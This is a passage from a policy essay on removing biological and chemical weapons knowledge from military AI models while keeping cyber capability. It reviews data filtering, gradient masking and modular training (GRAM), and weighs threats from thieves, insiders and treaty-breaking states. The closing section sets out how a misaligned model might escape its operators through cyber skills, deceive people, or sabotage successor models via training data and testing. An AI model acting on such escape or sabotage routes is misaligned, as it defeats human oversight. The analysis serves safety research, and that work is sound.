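It is hard to say whether 10 million stray tokens would matter, because later results on the durability of filtering differ from those of *Deep Ignorance*. The 2026 experiments below used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* did, and their results are less encouraging.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medicine out of the training data as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. After training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, their largest model, with about a billion weights, predicted medical text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data. Rathi and Radford, who also removed medicine, found that undoing the filtering of whole documents took only 1.5 times as much retraining as undoing RMU. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that filtering had an advantage of more than ten times over suppression methods.

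Different measures of recovery may explain some of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions, while the other two studies measured how well a model predicts the next word. A model could get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary before it learns many facts. The smaller models were also trained on far less text, so their unfiltered versions were easier to match. But nobody has shown that these differences explain the whole gap, and a developer should not assume that a filtered model can be trained on 300 million tokens about a removed subject and still be of little use.

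*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examines models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers left viral proteins out of the training data. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and about as good at predicting others, but further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability. That training cost no more than about $80 in computing, even for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights.

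Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. They treat the 300-million-token run as a full recovery, but EleutherAI says it was not. They are still right that computing is no obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues expect the obstacle to be a shortage of good text on the subject. Even WMDP's harmless stand-ins were expensive to produce, and dangerous material would be harder to collect. That shortage might stop a thief or a lone insider, but it would hardly stop a government, whose biodefence laboratories already have such papers.

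All these experiments retrained a model on the subject its makers had removed, so they don't contradict the Wikipedia result. Filtering protects a state well against its own accidents, but it does little to stop the state from deliberately putting the knowledge back.

### Making a filter stronger

Removing whole documents discards harmless text and misses short dangerous passages in the documents that remain. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early model, learned some French from a few phrases quoted in English documents. They therefore trained a classifier to label individual tokens. In an article about growing vegetables in water, for example, it might hide only the words about food poisoning and let the model learn from the rest.

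The largest model trained with hidden tokens, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computing by a factor of about 30. Hiding tokens also did less harm to the model's performance in biology, and undoing it took about 13 times as much retraining as undoing RMU.

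They also asked filtered models about the missing subject, and some answers were fluent but false. One told the user that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer and heart disease. An answer like this would leave a field medic worse off than a refusal would, so a military model has to recognise gaps in its knowledge and refer people to a specialist. Rathi and Radford tried to teach their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained without whole documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with hidden tokens learned the distinction better than the unfiltered model did.

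Glarou and Jaggi made filtering more durable by applying gradient ascent to some of the removed documents once every 50 training steps. Gradient ascent did little harm to general ability when used during training instead of afterwards. Restoring the billion-weight model's performance on medical text then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size.

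Filtering may work better or worse on larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, and Maiwald and colleagues saw the same with proteins. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that larger models learn more from each example and might work out a missing subject from harmless text. The models that armed forces want are far larger than any in these experiments.

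### When someone supplies the missing text

Roger pointed out that a model can still use material a user gives it, and no improvement to the word list will fix this. O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a different hazardous paper. The filtered models did little better than guessing when they saw only the question (closed-book), but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they also saw the abstract (open-book).

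Circuit breaking did prevent models from using the abstracts, so the researchers recommend combining it with filtering. The combination would help a company that keeps its weights private, but it would do less for a state that fine-tunes its own copy, because fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking.

The open-book test was easy in one respect, because each abstract contained the answer. A person trying to make a weapon would have to find the right documents among thousands and combine them. As O'Brien and colleagues note, someone who can find such a document can also read it without a model's help. These points are less reassuring when AI agents can search for documents themselves.

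The researchers also suggest a use for the weakness. A developer could train one filtered model and keep a reference database on the removed subject. Everyone would get the model, but only trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, would get it with the database attached.

A military could use this instead of a separate specialist model. Its laboratories would use the same model as the rest of the armed forces, so theirs would not fall out of date. The ministry could record every document a user opened and, in an emergency, give a field hospital access to one part of the database within minutes. But the database would hold the most sensitive material in one place, where a thief could take it without needing the model. Its administrators could also gradually open it to more offices, as agencies tend to do. And a model that looks up each fact may not match one that has learned the subject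 thoroughly, since the filtered models did slightly worse even when the answer was in the text they were given.

### What developers filter today

Most leading developers use some basic filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, but they publish little about it. EleutherAI gives the example of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS. OpenAI reported filtering the model's data for safety but, like other developers, didn't describe the method, how much it removed or the effect on the model. EleutherAI attributes such secrecy to competition and fear of copyright lawsuits.

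The documents for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are not much more specific. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions filtering to reduce personal information. Armed forces would have good reason to want this model, because the card says it reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

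A second document, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the European Union's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, filtered for "quality and safety". It doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI also screens out content that is illegal under EU law, but virology papers are legal. Its web crawler collected material from academic and research repositories, the kind of source in which Li and colleagues found their hazardous papers. OpenAI's earlier models generated some of the training text, so a filter would have to screen that text too, because it could contain weapons knowledge that the new model would learn.

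OpenAI may well filter out weapons knowledge as a safety measure, but a defence ministry can't tell from these documents. It would have to ask OpenAI or test the model.

Developers of biological models have been more open. Maiwald and colleagues report that the makers of Evo 2, a genome model, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left many viral proteins out of its training data.

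*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for work on filters that developers could share. If the leading companies all used the same filter, a state that disliked the gap in one model's knowledge would find the same gap in competitors' models. That would weaken threats to change suppliers, such as the one the US Defense Department used against Anthropic.

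### A decision that comes before the contract

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that filtering training data has a lasting effect because it happens before the weights exist. For the same reason, a customer can't order it for a finished model. A ministry that buys one gets whatever knowledge the developer chose to leave in, possibly long before negotiations began. OpenAI's summary says its description of the training data covers GPT-6 Astra and all its later releases, so waiting for the next update would not help. If the developer didn't filter the data, the ministry can use unlearning, despite its weaknesses, or pay for a new model.

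A new model would be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues could afford to train many versions because all their training runs fit within a $476,000 computing contract. Few ministries would pay the price of a leading commercial model for a second model with less knowledge.

A developer could instead filter the training data for the model it sells to everybody and teach the subject to a specialist version afterwards. Here it is an advantage that retraining takes little data. The 300 million tokens used in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment were less than 0.1% of the models' original training data. However, the retrained models never quite matched the unfiltered one, so biodefence scientists might get a poorer assistant. Drug companies and universities would also have to apply for the specialist version or do without it, and they might prefer a competitor's unfiltered model.

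Mistakes are also hard to correct, because a filter's real effect appears only in the finished model. Chen and colleagues added a second check to their filter, using the detection method that had scored best in their tests. The resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. Their model was experimental, but a developer who made the same mistake with a flagship model could lose months of work. A filter that removes too much is easier to correct, since the developer can teach the missing material later. This favours filtering broadly, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering also seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. But a broad filter removes more of the knowledge medics need, which the developer would have to restore before delivering the model.

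The ministry's problem would be much smaller if one training run could produce both versions. Maiwald and colleagues mention methods that may do this by confining a subject to a small group of weights that the developer can remove before delivery.

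## Models with parts that can be switched off

To get two versions of a model from one training run, a developer has to control where the model stores its knowledge of a subject. Ordinary training doesn't allow this, because after each batch of text it adjusts nearly every weight according to the gradient, a list of how much each weight should change.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to confine what a network learns about a subject to one part of the network. The developer labels the training text by subject and blocks some of the weight updates, so that text on the chosen subject changes only that part. In the reading club's case, the chatbot would read every novel to the end, but it would store the endings in weights that the developer deletes before delivery.

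### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* describes a refined version from December 2025, selective gradient masking (SGTM). The developer reserves a few weights in every layer for the subject to be removed. What happens next depends on the label of each piece of text:

- Text on the subject passes through the whole network but changes only the reserved weights.
- Text that is certainly about something else passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, and changes only the other weights. The rest of the network thereby learns to work without the reserved part.
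- Text without a clear label passes through the whole network and can change any weight.

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

The researchers tried this on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. Biology made up 3.7% of the text. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another that also lacked the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment (the strict filter).

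The researchers measured the damage as wasted computing. On general knowledge, SGTM wasted 6%, meaning that an ordinary model could have reached the same level with 6% less computing. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, it wasted 38%, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. On biology, it wasted 99%, slightly more than either filter. Removing articles on the military and warfare instead gave similar results, so the method doesn't depend on anything peculiar to biology. But the 38% loss is a problem for military medics, because medicine is closely related to the biology that SGTM removed.

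The removal was fairly durable. The researchers retrained the finished models on biology text until they predicted it as well as an ordinary model. This took 92 million tokens for SGTM, the same as for the strict filter, but only 13 million for a model treated with RMU. Undoing SGTM therefore took about two thirds as much biology text as the whole Wikipedia collection contained, which was about 137 million tokens.

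SGTM left the model very poor at biology even before the deletion, when it should still have known the subject, with a penalty of 85%. This matters for the proposal because a biodefence laboratory would have little use for that version. When the researchers blocked fewer of the adjustments, the penalty before deletion fell to 30%, but the penalty afterwards also fell, from 99% to 88%. This version would suit the laboratory better, but the deletion would remove somewhat less biology knowledge from the model everyone else uses.

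### Several subjects in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, deal with several subjects at once and make the knowledgeable version much better. Most of them work at AE Studio, a company that did the research with Anthropic. Their method is GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer has a large general part, the core, and beside it one small module per subject, about a tenth as wide. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are on:

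h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

Here h_in is the list of numbers that enters the layer, h_out is the list that leaves it, and Eᵢ is what part i does to the numbers. The switch mᵢ is 1 if part i is on and 0 if it is off, and it is always 1 for the core. Many commercial models also divide their layers into parts, called experts, but their networks learn which experts to use for each word. In GRAM, the label on the text determines which module is on during training, and the operator decides afterwards.

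When the model trains on virology papers, the core and the virology module predict the next word together. The module always learns, but the core learns only part of the time (half the time in the main experiment). When the model trains on general text, the core always learns. In a fifth of those batches, a randomly chosen module is switched on and learns too, which trains the core to work with or without a module.

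The researchers measure performance with a compute ratio:

CR = L⁻¹(ℓ_model) / L⁻¹(ℓ_baseline)

The baseline is an ordinary model trained on everything. The loss, ℓ, measures how badly a model predicts text on a given subject. L gives the baseline's loss at each training step, and its inverse, L⁻¹, gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given loss. If the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and a model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did at step 4,000, that model's compute ratio for virology is 4,000/10,000, or 0.4. The ratio should be near 1 for subjects the customer should have and low for subjects it should not.

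The first test used children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. One prompt began with a boy who hears a strange whirring sound before dawn. With the alien module on, he finds a small alien in his yard. With the module deleted, the story still makes sense, but he sees tiny robots working in the fields instead.

Developers have to trade general ability against thorough removal when they decide how often the core learns from specialist text. In the story tests, a core that never learned from it had a ratio of 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics. Those ratios rose to 0.97 and 0.89 when the core always learned from it.

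### Virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

The second test is much closer to the proposal. Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on about 16 billion tokens of web text, program code and general scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each subject had its own module.

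They compared GRAM with three alternatives. Data filtering needed five separate models. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) began with a filtered model and added a small set of extra weights for each subject. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trained a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about a subject. The table gives the average compute ratios that Roland and colleagues report on their project page. The last column gives the ratios after they retrained each model on about half a million tokens of a removed subject.

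| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 |
| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| Filtering plus LoRA | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| MaxEnt | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 |

Deleting a GRAM module removed nearly as much knowledge as never training on the subject, and GRAM required a fifth as much training as five filtered models. MaxEnt at first seemed to remove the most knowledge, but a little retraining restored nearly all of it. After retraining, GRAM recovered slightly more than the filtered models did, probably because its core had been trained on half of the specialist batches.

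LoRA did as well as GRAM here and is simpler to use, but GRAM did better when the researchers switched on all four subjects together. GRAM's ratio for virology was then 0.948, while LoRA's fell to 0.780, and LoRA's general ability fell too. GRAM's ratio for general text also dropped, from 0.960 with only virology on to 0.902 with all four subjects on. A customer who wants many subjects at once may therefore get a model with slightly weaker general ability.

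The third test repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The ratios for removed subjects at three of these sizes follow.

| Weights | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering, after retraining | GRAM, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.665 | 0.704 | 1.051 | 1.089 |
| 800 million | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.579 | 0.613 |
| 5 billion | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.449 | 0.448 |

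Both methods appear to improve as models grow, although the researchers trained only one model of each kind at 5 billion weights. The trend is less impressive because the retraining always used the same half a million tokens, which was about a fifth of what the smallest models had originally seen on each subject but only 0.2% of what the largest had. A government trying to restore a subject would not limit itself to a fixed half a million tokens.

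The ratios also compare each model with a baseline of its own size, whereas the weapons risk depends on what the model can do. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A model with 5 billion weights that has done 42% of its training has used about 16 times as much computing as the full training of the 800-million-weight model.

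### The profile a military would order

With four modules, each on or off, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 capability profiles. The proposal settles two of the switches, because it wants cybersecurity on and virology off. It leaves nuclear physics and specialised code to the customer, so four of the 16 profiles would fit. An American force might switch on both. The simplest of the four profiles has only the cybersecurity module on. If the switches are in the order core, virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code, it is

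m = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0)

and every layer computes

h_out = E_core(h_in) + E_cyber(h_in)

Roland and colleagues tested this profile as one of their five, but they published its results only as part of the averages. They did publish a score for each subject when virology alone was on: 0.760 for cybersecurity, 0.650 for nuclear physics and 0.070 for Lisp, all of which were off. If a removed subject scores about the same whichever other module is on, the missing score for virology follows from the average for removed subjects:

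4 × 0.543 − (0.760 + 0.650 + 0.070) ≈ 0.69

The assumption is reasonable, because in the children's stories the scores for removed topics differed by less than 0.02 between profiles. The military profile would then look roughly like this.

| Subject | Switch | Estimated compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Always on | 0.96 |
| Cybersecurity | On | 0.96 |
| Virology | Off | 0.69 |
| Nuclear physics | Off | 0.65 |
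| Lisp | Off | 0.07 |

Turning off the virology module lowers virology performance from about 0.99 to 0.69, while cybersecurity performance stays close to that of a model trained on all the data. This supports the fourth premise, that a developer can separate the two bodies of knowledge.

The ratio for virology is as high as 0.69 because most of what a small model needs to predict a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, which it learns from other papers. It doesn't mean that the model knows 69% of virology. Lisp falls to 0.07 because its notation looks like little else in the training data. When Roland and colleagues examined single sentences, the extra errors fell mainly on specialised terms, but they had picked those sentences to illustrate the point.

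Some virology probably stayed in the core, however. The researchers took their virology papers from a medical archive but did not search the web text for virology, so any virology in it went into the core. A real developer would have to sort the web text too.

The virology module also covers only part of what the treaties ban. Anthrax is caused by a bacterium and saxitoxin is a poison, so neither belongs to virology. Nobody tested a module for chemical weapons. Adding modules would probably be manageable, since GRAM handled 20 separate topics in children's stories with only slightly weaker removal. But as with unlearning, it is difficult to decide which chemistry counts as weapons knowledge.

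The experiment shows less about offensive cyber capability than the word "cybersecurity" suggests. The module learned from academic papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, while the core learned separately from more than two billion tokens of program code. A state wants a model that can find a flaw in a real system, but no one tested whether this one could with any of its modules on.

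### Unlabelled and mislabelled text

All of this depends on labels, and no classifier labels trillions of tokens perfectly. With filtering, a virology paper that the classifier misses stays in the training data, and the model learns from it as it would from any other document. Gradient routing can reduce the effect of these mistakes.

Researchers measured this leakage in SGTM using children's stories in English and Spanish. They tried to remove Spanish from a small model after leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. A smaller share leaked into the rest of the network in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

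This probably happens because labelled text makes the reserved weights good at Spanish early in training. The model then relies mostly on those weights when it processes unlabelled Spanish, so training on that text mostly changes them. Researchers call this absorption.

Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels across all their data in a test on models with 400 million weights. Filtering treated the unlabelled text as general text, so the filtered model trained on a good deal of virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. GRAM kept every module on for unlabelled text and updated the whole network. After the researchers deleted all four modules, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering. A lower ratio on these subjects means better removal. Retraining raised GRAM's ratio to 0.76, still below the filtered model's. GRAM did slightly worse on general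 text, with a ratio of 0.96 instead of 0.99.

This is the best argument for GRAM over filtering, but the researchers hid the labels at random, and a real classifier's mistakes follow patterns. The classifier might catch nearly every journal article and miss forum posts, old scanned reports or documents in Russian. A module that has learned from journal articles may absorb the missed documents less well. GRAM also helps mainly when a label is missing. If the classifier confidently labels a virology document as general text, the core learns from it much as a badly filtered model would. A developer using GRAM should therefore leave doubtful documents unlabelled.

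### From experiment to military model

A ministry can't yet buy such a model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that the company hasn't applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues expect building GRAM into commercial training to take a lot of work and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

They name overlapping subjects as a limit that perhaps no method can overcome. If the knowledge needed to treat a disease is the same as the knowledge needed to spread it, anyone whose module is switched off loses both. GRAM offers a partial remedy, since an operator can set a module's switch anywhere between 0 and 1. As the setting rises, the model's ability in the subject rises smoothly and its general ability hardly changes. But there is no evidence that an intermediate setting gives a medic the knowledge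 for treatment while withholding the knowledge for spreading the disease, and it may make the model worse at all of virology.

Another problem is that GRAM itself has been tested only on models with up to 5 billion weights, and a leading commercial model may be hundreds of times larger. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since used gradient routing in models with 8 billion weights that learned by trial and error, and in models with 32 billion weights during fine-tuning, but those experiments removed unwanted behaviors rather than knowledge of a subject.

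Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the later training that turns the network into a useful assistant would strengthen the separation or weaken it. If human raters reward good answers about viruses while the virology module is on, for example, some of what the model learns may be stored in the core, and deleting the module won't remove it. The armed force would then add its own fine-tuning. GRAM would probably withstand harmless fine-tuning, as filtering did in *Deep Ignorance*, but Roland and colleagues retrained their models only on the removed subjects, so the fifth premise hasn't been tested in this way.

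Their reliance on loss is another weakness. Loss usually predicts how well a model does on real tasks, but it averages over every word, so a model could predict virology papers badly overall and still give the one answer a weapon-maker needs.

Finally, a user can still paste the missing subject into a prompt. In a LessWrong discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, a reader asked whether removal remains useful once models can learn continually or work out a subject for themselves. The reply was that a developer can monitor prompts for large amounts of virology, and that feeding a model millions of tokens at least takes computing power. But a developer usually can't see the prompts on a classified military network, so the ministry would have to monitor them.

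*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes one of two newer methods for building the parts. It moves biology or cyber knowledge into removable experts in existing models, so a ministry would not have to wait for a new training run. But moving knowledge is harder than putting it in the right place from the start. In one test, the remaining parts of the model still scored 64.3% on biology after relocation, compared with 68.4% when the researchers used only SGTM's masking rule.

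Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, work on a much finer scale. They trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own small, partly shared set of neurons. Switching off an article's neurons removes facts that appear nowhere else but keeps facts that other articles repeat. An army might use this method to withdraw a single classified manual. The method suits virology less well, because the basic facts appear in thousands of sources and are therefore stored in the shared part of the network.

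### Who holds the modules

A module that is switched off, unlike one that is deleted, is still in the file, and anyone who controls the weights can change its setting from 0 to 1. Ghosal and colleagues make the same distinction for their method, in which an operator can either leave a source's neurons inactive or set them to zero permanently. A military version with its virology module switched off but not deleted would be no safer from misuse by its owner than one with a classifier.

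Reversibility still has an advantage, because a state gives up less if it can restore the removed knowledge. In the invented example of the ministry, suspicion of a rival raised the total loss from removal to 11, above the security benefit of 10. The lost option to build a weapon one day accounted for 6 of the 11. If the ministry could recover a stored module within days, it would lose only a little time. Suppose this reduces that part of the loss from 6 to 1. The total falls to 6, and the ministry keeps the removal despite its suspicion. The defensive loss would also shrink, because field hospitals and laboratories could use the module much as they would use the reference database suggested for a filtered model.

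The objection is that the same switch lowers the security benefit of removal. The argument for removal over refusals and classifiers was that somebody would have to supply the missing knowledge, but a stored module already contains it. In the largest GRAM model, each module had about 351 million weights, or 7% of the total. At the same proportion, the module for a model with a trillion weights would be about 140 gigabytes, small enough for a memory stick. The security benefit therefore depends on who can access the module. If easy access halved the benefit in the example from 10 to 5, the drawbacks of removal, set at 6, would outweigh it.

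**The developer keeps the module.** The state receives a model without the module and has to ask the developer when it needs virology. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) similarly proposes giving dual-use answers only to verified users, but here the developer controls the knowledge as well as the answers. This is the strongest check on the state and therefore the option least likely to survive a negotiation. The US Defense Department objected to calling Anthropic for an exception in the middle of an operation, and it would have to make the same kind of call to get the module. A state would also worry that the developer might refuse, go bankrupt or have the module stolen.

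**The developer deletes it.** No one can then steal the module or argue over it. This makes most sense for models whose weights anyone can download. In a statement on such models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that released weights can't be withdrawn and mentions modular training as a promising way to make these models safer. But a government could restore the deleted knowledge using papers from its biodefence laboratories. The LoRA results show that, with about 40 million tokens of papers, a developer can teach a filtered model a subject almost as well as if it had been in the training data from the start.

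**The state receives everything.** This version is the easiest to sell to a ministry, because the ministry gets the full model and decides where each module goes. It could delete the virology module from every copy on its general networks and keep one copy at a biodefence laboratory, on machines that take two officials to unlock. This would limit what a dishonest clerk or a hacker on the general network could get, but the government could still load the module for a weapons team by signing an order, and it could not prove to a rival that it hadn't.

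A ministry that really wants to protect itself from its own staff should choose the last arrangement, because it gets most of the benefit and keeps its laboratories supplied. A developer that wants to restrain the ministry should not accept it. If the developer kept the module, it would have some control over ordinary requests for access, but not over a government prepared to train a replacement.

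## Which dangers the removal reduces when cyber capability stays

If the state and the developer agree on who holds the modules, and the removal works as designed, the armed forces will have a model that can break into computer networks but has almost no knowledge of how to make biological or chemical weapons. How much this improves safety depends on what an attacker lacks. Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, materials, laboratory skill and usually an organisation that can pay for the work and keep it secret. If an attacker already has the knowledge, or lacks everything else, removing it from the model changes little.

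How much the removal helps therefore depends on whether the danger is a thief who copies the model, an insider who misuses it, a government that breaks the treaty, or a model with aims of its own.

### How much AI helps a beginner in biology

Two studies from February 2026 measured how much language models help people who have little training in biology, and their results at first appear to conflict.

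Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models as well as the internet were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had taken four of the eight tests, and novices with AI beat them on three. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did using them, so the novices weren't getting the best out of them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

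*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial held in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. A randomly chosen 77 had access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

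Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). AI seemed to help with growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but that difference could be due to chance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

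So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial was also easier than a real attempt, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials.

One explanation for the result is that the real barrier is practical skill, which a chatbot can't teach. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) checked this against the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task began with planning at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having got the plan right, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked,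 so the success rate in the practical part may have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%). Many of the others had received bad advice from the models, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

The 29 may have been the more able participants, so 41% is an upper estimate. But the reanalysis still suggests that repeating the trial with current models would show a larger effect.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also think people overrate practical skill as a barrier. They estimate that a beginner needs weeks to learn basic manual techniques without supervision and weeks to months to learn to carry out a whole procedure reliably. Learning to work out why an experiment failed in a new way takes years, they say, but they argue that some of this expert judgement is unnecessary for a dangerous result. By contrast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found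 in her history of weapons programmes that they depended heavily on skills that scientists built up together.

The disagreement is smaller if known weapons and new ones present different obstacles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 makes this distinction. The company judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but, with some uncertainty, that it can't replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives that model the same rating. Missing knowledge is therefore most likely to stop a person who has some training and wants to copy an existing weapon.

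### A thief with a copy of the model

A thief who copies a model's weights escapes the classifiers and monitoring that developers rely on heavily. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company can offer Fable to everyone because of its biology and cyber safeguards. Anyone who stole the weights would have the model's biology and cyber knowledge in much the same form as the AI group had in the laboratory trial. The model would still have its refusals, but the thief could train them away. Missing knowledge is harder to replace, so if the weights are stolen, removal offers better protection than the other safeguards do.

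The value of the removal depends on who steals the model. The most likely thief is a foreign intelligence service, which would want the model for its hacking skills and whose government has its own biologists. The removal would matter more if the copy reached criminals or terrorists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempted biological attacks are not known to have harmed anyone. Its later nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. Good advice might have made such a group's attacks more harmful.

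But a group like that can also download an open-weight model for free, and the best of these already score well on tests of hazardous biology. Removing the knowledge from the military model takes away only what it could have added to the free ones. That may be a lot if the military model is far ahead of them, but very little otherwise.

Someone who stole the model would get all of its cyber capability. The WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals with a single hacking tool leaked from the NSA. A stolen model could look for new software flaws and write new tools, and its owner could not recall it.

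### An insider

A rogue insider has permission to use the model and doesn't have to steal anything. If the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker had years of experience with anthrax and worked in a laboratory that stocked it. He could have learned little from an AI model. Today such a person would probably also have access to the specialist model, so removing knowledge from the general one wouldn't hinder them.

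Most people with access to a general military model are in a very different position. A supply clerk with a biology degree who decided to copy a known weapon would have some training but no experience working on anything dangerous, which is close to the case where Anthropic thinks its models could help. Getting materials and a place to work would still be serious obstacles. The clerk's missing knowledge would be another, and removing that knowledge from the model would leave this obstacle in place.

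If the clerk tried a commercial model at home, classifiers would probably block the most dangerous questions. Claude Gov has no classifier that can stop an answer. Removing the knowledge from a general military model would therefore restore a protection that the military version lost. The case for the proposal is strongest for this kind of model because it has many ordinary users and few other safeguards.

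The removal does not stop the clerk from using the model to get into a former partner's bank account or a political party's emails. The ministry could log every request and prosecute offenders, but it would then be relying on deterrence, as it would for biological weapons if it had left that knowledge in the model.

### A government that breaks the treaty

A government that decides to cheat needs the model's knowledge least. The Soviet Union ran its weapons programme without AI, and a modern state with experienced scientists could do the same. If it wanted AI help, it could retrain a copy of the model on papers from its own defence laboratories.

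A poorer state with competent biologists but no weapons experts might gain more from a model with this knowledge. Its main problem would be the shortage of rare expertise, which Anthropic thinks its models can't yet make up for. Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below that level. If later models overcome them, a model with full knowledge could spare such a state years of recruitment. Removing the knowledge would then matter more, though the government could still order its engineers to restore it.

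An order to restore the removed knowledge would involve more people, who would have to collect the papers, retrain the model and test it. Any of them might reveal the work, as a defector revealed the true size of the Soviet biological weapons programme to Western governments. However, a weapons programme already has many people who could expose it, and retraining might add only a dozen engineers, so the extra chance of exposure is small.

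A government that cheats but lacks expertise could even use the model's retained cyber capability to steal research from another country's laboratories.

### A misaligned model

A misaligned model has no body, so to use a biological weapon it would have to hire, persuade or deceive people, or take control of an automated laboratory. Materials and organisation are therefore larger obstacles for it than for a human attacker. Roger is right that a model which knows no biology would struggle to make a credible biological threat. But the military version would keep the cyber skills that help a model escape from its operators.

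CNAS argues that misalignment is most dangerous in models that are good at cyber operations or AI research, because the harm may be irreversible. Whether a model could escape to outside computers depends on its internet access, how well its operators have isolated it, and whether their defences match its abilities. CNAS considers this a recent problem, since the models of 2025 lacked the necessary skill. A model that helps with AI research could do lasting damage without escaping. It might write training data that passes its faults to a successor, or miss those faults when it tests the successor, and each new generation could pass them on.

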